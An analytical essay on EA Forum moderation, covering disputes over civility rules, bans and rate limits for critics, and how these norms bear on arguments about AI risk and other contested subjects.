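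The harsh wording of a criticism usually adds little beyond showing how strongly the writer feels. A better argument for tolerating rude people is that someone who doesn't mind giving offence may also be the first to say what everyone else is too polite or too nervous to mention, and a ban removes those observations along with the insults. Politeness also takes skill. The user who defended Halstead's brief accusation worried that anyone who wasn't extremely good at sounding balanced and charitable would offend part of the audience, whatever the merits of their case. These are reasons to be slow to ban people, but much weaker reasons to let a sneer pass without comment, because a critic can usually remove the sneer and keep the point.

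### Who bears the cost?

According to Gertler, the moderators heard complaints like Carey's, that tone policing made the Forum stifling, about as often as complaints that unchecked rudeness made it unpleasant to use. New users were no more likely than others to want stricter moderation, and many experienced members whom Gertler respected wanted it. Similar numbers of complaints don't prove that the balance was right, however, because people who have given up on a site for either reason don't usually write to its moderators.

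The Torres thread shows how hostility can alienate even people who agree with part of a criticism. The CSER co-director, who came from Ireland, a country shaped by colonialism, found the insinuation of white supremacy so upsetting that it made further discussion impossible. Yet the co-director agreed with Torres that longtermism had grown out of a few elite British and American circles and needed people from elsewhere to challenge it. The co-director thought Torres's approach made that case harder to argue and put off the people it was meant to bring in.

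Another long-standing user, with more than 2,500 karma, had mostly stopped posting and explained why by reposting a LessWrong essay from an anonymous account. Sabien's *Killing Socrates* argued that a critic who only attacks, and never defends a position of their own, leaves all the work of explaining to the author. It said that one such critic is good for a community, but that many of them drive authors away, which raises the proportion of critics and drives out more authors. Sabien drew on the experience of Vaniver, a LessWrong user who had asked former authors what would get them to write more. They said that harsh comments were a huge drawback, and they complained most often about a commenter who didn't write posts.

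Replies to the repost made similar points. One person had heard from several central figures in effective altruism that they hated posting on the Forum and were afraid of the comments. This person also regretted some of their own contributions, including a set of prediction markets on whether leading members would be convicted of fraud. Another wanted authors to be able to turn comments off, and had seen people who once admitted they were scared of posting join pile-ons against others. A third posted only when strong feeling outweighed their anxiety, which sometimes happened only with subjects like scandals. If many people are like that, harsh comments both reduce how much they write and shift what gets written towards drama.

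This is good evidence that criticism can be frightening, but weaker evidence for enforcing civility, because Sabien's critic can be perfectly polite. Endless requests for definitions, demands for rigour and a 3,300-word post on one flaw in someone else's work (Sabien's example) don't break the EA Forum's rule against sneering and snark. To protect authors from these, moderators would have to restrict criticism itself, which would make Carey's objection much stronger. The third commenter was anxious even though they thought the Forum already kept needless rudeness down better than Reddit did.

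Sarah Cheng replied to Sempere in *Some quick responses to Nuño’s article about EA Forum stewardship*, speaking personally, not for CEA. Cheng said the essay hadn't seemed harsh, and skipped its section on moderation, having not worked on it. But Cheng defended making the site easier for newcomers, whom Cheng considered some of its most valuable contributors. Newcomers have a particular stake in civility. When they get a cutting reply, they lack the friends in the thread and the sense of who is being unfair that an established user would probably have.

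### Do moderators treat critics more harshly than insiders?

John Salter, a Forum user, made a broad version of this charge in the 2024 thread. He wrote that no self-interested person would complain about the Forum's cost, because moderators and CEA could quietly ban anyone without evidence or due process. Will Bradshaw replied that he had repeatedly heard exactly that complaint about cost on the Forum, from many people, including Salter, and that if CEA was trying to suppress it, it was doing a very bad job. Bradshaw was right about the cost complaint, since Sempere's post, which linked to an essay making it, had 192 karma.

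The charge is harder to dismiss when the critic has also been rude. After Torres was banned for 20 years for evading an earlier ban, one user objected that the moderators had taken no meaningful action against a member of the in-group for repeated and harmful violations. Asked for examples, the user mentioned various comments by one person, some of which had drawn only warnings, but this was too vague for anyone to check.

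Halstead and Torres make a better comparison, because they broke rules in the same thread and the moderators announced both decisions together. Torres, the critic, got a year's ban, while Halstead, the insider, got a warning and later an apology. But Torres had insulted and sworn at someone and kept accusing that person of lying, whereas Halstead had made accusations that he could later support. Gertler had also insisted that the rule about evidence should protect unpopular people too, so the warning to Halstead, which Carey cited as overreach, was partly an attempt to give Torres the same protection as anyone else.

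Gertler also mentioned several unpleasant personal interactions with Torres. Several moderators wrote the ban notice together after a long discussion, which makes it less likely that a grudge influenced the decision. But moderators who share a dislike of someone may not notice that it is affecting them.

Some moderators worry that it might. Will Aldred announced a six-month ban for trolling against a user who had mostly written against what they saw as groupthink on the Forum. Aldred admitted to a twinge of concern about making the Forum more of an echo chamber, but thought that most online spaces fill up with trolling if nobody resists it. The moderation team already hides users' names from some moderators when it investigates votes. It could also remove the names and targets from a batch of old rude comments, then ask moderators who don't recognise the comments what response each one deserves.

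## How have the norms affected arguments about AI risk and other contested subjects?

In 2023 an undergraduate philosophy student published a post on the Forum arguing that Eliezer Yudkowsky is frequently, confidently and egregiously wrong. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and was among the first to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The student thought the warning had probably done more good than harm, but called their own post a hit piece. Its three main examples were about whether a being physically identical to a person could lack consciousness, how a rational agent should make decisions, and whether animals are conscious, rather than about AI risk.

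### The post about Yudkowsky

The moderators objected to some insults, which the author later edited, and moved the post to Personal Blog, explaining that "the connection to EA and doing good better is not that clear". The author accepted this, but many readers didn't. Yudkowsky's opinions on AI are influential in the movement, so anyone who relies on them has reason to care how reliable he is on other subjects.

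One user argued that moderators should be cautious about anything that discourages critique, and should by default take no formal action against criticism that contains substantive discussion. Another was annoyed that the objections had gone unanswered for more than a week, and felt less interested in the Forum as a result. Someone else made the opposite complaint, that the Forum had hosted a bad-faith attack for about 20 hours before the moderators acted, and thought an early disclaimer would have been milder and more useful.

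Two moderators eventually replied, each speaking only for themselves. The one who had written the notice called it "unambiguously bad". A colleague had suggested in the team's chat that the post was only loosely connected to doing good, and the moderator, who was in a hurry, hadn't questioned this. The moderator wasn't sure but now thought the team probably shouldn't have moved the post, and moved it back.

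The second moderator, who had pushed hardest for the move, admitted being wrong about the post's relevance. The moderator had seen people "loving to hate on Yudkowsky" for more than ten years and said that this might have caused them to overreact and shouldn't have influenced the decision. They would have preferred to leave the post where it was and ask the author to cut the insults and explain why the subject mattered. They also wanted the team to write longer notices that always make clear that criticism is welcome.

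Both moderators still objected to the insults. The first wanted to protect whistleblowing and serious criticism of people's work, but didn't want writers to think they could get an "inflammatory and misleading" post featured by calling it criticism. The second said the decision was probably a mistake but not a blunder, partly because readers had split almost evenly over the notice. At first 21 agreed with it and 18 disagreed; later 22 agreed and 23 disagreed.

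The post probably lost few readers because of the move. It was already in the Community section, which has its own list, and as far as the moderators could tell, the only change was a small "personal blog" icon beside the title. A post outside that section would have disappeared from the Frontpage for anyone who wasn't logged in. The notice may have mattered more than the move, because would-be critics learned from it that the moderators saw little connection between Yudkowsky's reliability and doing good.

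Yudkowsky objected in the comments to both the content and the order of the argument. He thought a writer who has to make personal attacks should make them only after presenting the points that support them, but this post opened with them. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Yudkowsky was far too confident on all three subjects, but that none of his views on them was as absurd as the post claimed.

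The Forum has also carried a much more measured attack on Yudkowsky's record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* draws on old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to argue that a series of dramatic, confident beliefs about technology guided his career. It argues that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong and that most of the rest look overconfident. This criticism is at least as damaging as anything in the student's post, and its relevance is obvious because it is about AI. Writers can evidently judge Yudkowsky harshly without insulting him. The moderators' real error in 2023 was about relevance, so the civility rule can't be blamed for it.

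### The limit on Yarrow Bouchard

Yarrow Bouchard doubts that AI will soon be able to do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many of the Forum's most active users expect AGI within years, and she has argued with them at length.

Bouchard had trouble with rate limits before the moderators stepped in. In December 2025 she complained in *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard, 2023), a thread she has kept adding to, that the automatic system had cut her to one comment a day until she earned 25 net karma on new comments. She had more than 1,000 karma at the time, and all 24 of her posts had positive scores. She said that users had downvoted her for correcting the misuse of a machine learning term and for criticising a survey whose authors later revised their report. The limits made her reluctant to criticise certain organisations and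 books. She could have escaped the limit by deleting the unpopular comments, but she preferred to stay limited rather than censor herself.

Jason, who had objected to the automatic limits from the start, thought they would have a chilling effect. Bouchard had been downvoted on a post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Because votes are anonymous, her opponents in that argument might have cast the downvotes, and a handful of people had decided that everyone else would hear little from her on any subject. Jason again wanted a moderator to review such cases, this time before any limit took effect.

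Thomas Kwa, another user, looked through the comments she had linked to and thought people often downvoted because they saw bad reasoning that got in the way of discussion, not just an opinion they disliked. He suggested friendlier phrasing. But he also thought people are quicker to downvote someone they see as an outsider, especially one repeating arguments they believe they have already refuted. Bouchard answered that on a controversial subject people also disagree about whose reasoning is bad, so downvoting bad reasoning mostly means downvoting the other side.

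In January 2026 the moderators limited Bouchard to two comments a week, which was stricter than the software's restriction. The limit was temporary at first and then indefinite, and they warned her that a full ban might follow. Other users learned of this when someone asked why she couldn't discuss her Substack essays on the Forum.

Yarrow Bouchard called it "an editorial decision". As she understood it, the moderators either wanted a collaborative space without much debate or criticism, or disagreed with her thinking so deeply that they saw no point in hosting it. She said several times that she found their explanation confusing and might be misreading it. Toby Tremlett rejected almost all of this. He wrote that the reason was "the way that Yarrow disagrees with people, not the fact that they do". He listed repeated sneering and snark first, then unproductive disputes that wore people down,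 which he attributed to her reading others too literally and being too defensive. He had told her privately that critical voices like hers were crucial to the community.

Tremlett also pointed to "asymmetric effort ratios", a phrase he borrowed from a LessWrong moderator's explanation of a ban there. He recalled that Bouchard had once written almost a fifth of all the words on the Forum in a week. He said her long comments were often full of misunderstandings that took other people a lot of work to clear up. He thought she could be a valuable contributor in small doses, but that without a limit she became "unfairly taxing" to argue with.

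One user thought the comparison with LessWrong was backwards. The person banned there was known for very short comments, such as a bare request for examples, which took far more effort to answer than to write. Bouchard wrote long comments, published her own posts, and stated her criticisms openly. If the comments were bad, people could downvote them, and nobody has to answer a comment with a negative score. Vasco Grilo suggested that if the problem was volume, the moderators should limit words per week instead of comments.

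Tremlett replied that volume alone wasn't the problem, and that the misunderstandings made the effort so unequal. This concedes a good deal to Bouchard, because calling a comment a misunderstanding, unlike counting words, requires moderators to decide who is right about the subject, which here was often AGI. That part of the decision was at least partly editorial, even if Tremlett would have treated a believer in near-term AGI who wrote the same way no differently.

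A charge of snark needs examples, and Bouchard said she never got any. By her count, Tremlett sent her three private messages about moderation, totaling 971 words. She asked which comments were snarky, and he answered that he didn't have time to find them. By the third message, his main reason had changed from snark to unproductive disagreement. She first heard the point about a fifth of the Forum's words in the public thread, and said she would have responded to it if anyone had told her. Tremlett said he had tried to be specific, that the snark had been easier to explain than the broader problem, and that she would surely "disagree at length with any particular example".

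He may well have been right about that, but examples would also have helped everyone else judge the decision. The thread shows how much they were needed. Bouchard advised Tremlett to give people one or two examples, an explanation in plain English and perhaps a sample of what they should have written. He took this as snark. She said she had meant it sincerely, and began to wonder whether he had been reading all her comments that way.

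Bouchard also thought the moderators were ignoring real incivility. People had called her stupid, accused her of bad faith and used the laughing reaction to mock her. She said the moderators had removed none of the comments she reported and had replied publicly to only one. Tremlett answered that somebody motivated to find borderline cases would always find some, and that moderators did usually respond to mocking reactions, but in private. Both accounts can be true, because Bouchard wouldn't have seen private warnings sent to other users.

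Most of the users who commented opposed the limit. David Mathers, who had often argued with Bouchard, said that he found arguing with her stressful and thought her a bit reluctant to concede, but that she had spotted important things others had missed, including the flaw in the survey. Another user thought her opponents had sometimes behaved worse. The user who rejected the LessWrong comparison was worried about AI policy, which will need support from people with very different worldviews. This user wrote that Bouchard was probably more pleasant to argue with than 90% of people who don't already agree, so it was a bad sign if the Forum couldn't manage to argue with her.

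On the other side, someone who rarely commented thanked the moderators. They often stayed out of discussions because they had too little free time to answer comments as long as the ones in that thread. They said they were speaking up because the other replies might not be representative. That concern is reasonable, since people without the time to answer Bouchard would hardly have the time to defend a limit on her.

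Bouchard has kept posting under the limit. Between 3 and 7 June 2026, she posted two quick takes and five replies beneath them, so either the limit exempts her own threads or it is looser in practice than two comments a week. In late September, she offered to bet $20 for charity that four major news organisations would report by 2034 that an AI bubble had popped. But she can no longer freely answer other people's posts about AGI, where a sceptic's objections are most useful to readers.

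### A question about killing

A third dispute began when a user with a poor record on the Forum submitted a series of hypothetical questions, ending with whether murdering a meat eater could be considered "ethical". Moderators rejected the post, which almost nobody saw, and banned the user for a month. They cited the norm against material that advocates major harm or illegal activities, or that people may easily perceive as advocating them.

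Someone whose life a charity saves will probably go on to eat meat, and if farmed animals suffer enough, saving that person might do more harm than good. This "meat-eater problem" is a real philosophical problem, and Forum users have discussed it many times, usually as a question about where to donate.

Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda, both AI researchers, appealed against the ban. Objectors compared the post to the trolley problem, in which philosophers ask whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to save several others, and to the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about infanticide. Another user thought the moderators could defend removing the post but not punishing its author, because the author had no fair warning that the moderators would read a question as promoting violence. The moderator who issued the ban apologised for the notice, which they had written in a rush from a template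 they didn't like.

All three members of the appeal panel thought the norm made sense, but they split two to one on whether the post broke it. The dissenter saw no call to action. The other two thought the post broke the norm even though it was phrased as a philosophical question, but they disagreed about whether the right response was a temporary ban or a warning.

They found it easier to agree about the user's conduct. The user had −38 karma from 8 posts and 30 comments, had once published five weak posts in eight days, and had repeatedly submitted similar material. The panel was also more than 99% confident that the user had tried to post some of it from a second account and had apparently lied about this. It replaced the remaining three weeks of the ban with a warning and, for the same period, a limit of one comment every three days and one post a week.

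The panel called the original notice a mistake but wasn't sure whether the ban was also a mistake. The notice had mentioned the user's "subsequent behavior" without describing it, so readers thought the moderators had banned someone for a thought experiment. One objector softened their criticism after learning more about the background.

Ngo welcomed the use of a rate limit but opposed the rule. He argued that if moderators punish what people might perceive as advocacy, whoever is most hostile or craziest will always be able to restrict discussion. Effective altruism grew out of ideas that outsiders found offensive, such as giving animals' interests equal weight or saying that much development aid doesn't work. Nobody knew in advance which uncomfortable ideas would matter, and a movement that rules some out may be unable to correct its most basic mistakes. Ngo also doubted that people could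 simply raise such ideas more tactfully, because tactful people are mostly not the ones who come up with important new ideas.

One user, who works with health centres, replied that such conversations should happen, but in person or among people with similar expectations, because on a public forum they could lead to hostile articles, cost charities funding and put off newcomers. The user also doubted that leaving out a few topics would do much harm, and asked Ngo for an example of an early conversation that the Forum would censor now. Ngo answered that this was the wrong test, since people join effective altruism because they are comfortable with its founding controversies. In Ngo's view, the ideas at risk are those that members would find offensive today.

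That is a good answer, but it is a better argument for a narrower rule than for no rule. Another user proposed banning hypotheticals about murdering any identifiable kind of person. This would treat all targets alike, and writers could usually make the same point with a non-violent example. Someone asked whether it would rule out debating the death penalty, which has an obvious place in discussions of criminal justice, so the rule would need at least one exception. Even so, writers could apply it to their own drafts, which they can't do with a rule about what others might perceive. And even with the ban in this case, anyone could still make the underlying argument on the Forum that saving a meat eater's life does net harm.

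### Politics, race and population

The rule on party politics depends on a post's subject, not its author's side, so posts praising and attacking the same candidate should both go to Personal Blog. This makes the rule easier to apply evenly than a judgement about snark. But the move disadvantages such a post more than it did the one about Yudkowsky, unless the post is also in the Community section.

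On some heated subjects, the moderators leave the post up and step in before anyone has misbehaved. In a pinned notice under a post about falling birth rates, Tremlett asked people to read each other charitably and not to assume anything about others' values or backgrounds. He pointed out that someone can worry about population decline without holding any particular view on abortion. Such a notice doesn't sanction anyone, and it may help people with unpopular views by discouraging readers from guessing at their motives.

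Will Aldred worried that banning a critic of groupthink on the Forum for flamebait might make it more of an echo chamber. Bouchard also thinks the Forum is an echo chamber, but she would like stricter moderation. She complained in 2025 that its users reacted far too mildly to racism and played down clearly immoral behaviour.

### Are people keeping quiet?

Several people in these disputes described holding back. Bouchard avoided criticising some organisations because of the automatic limits, and the rare commenter avoided long arguments like hers. Ngo had considered leaving the movement, and said the quality of its discussion norms was one of his main considerations. These reports are sincere, but they support different conclusions, and all of them come from people who did speak up. The cases are also unusual, because most moderation never causes a public argument. They show that moderators'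 own opinions sometimes influence their decisions, but not whether the norms make people in general less willing to disagree about AI.

Part of the question would be fairly easy to study. Forum users can vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from giving it karma. LessWrong has the same feature, and Kwa thought that unpopular opinions there often get high karma along with many disagreement votes. He suggested comparing the two sites using their public data. If karma follows agreement more closely on the EA Forum, that would support Bouchard's complaint about downvotes. Finding out who never posts would take a survey that also reached people who only read the Forum or have stopped using it.
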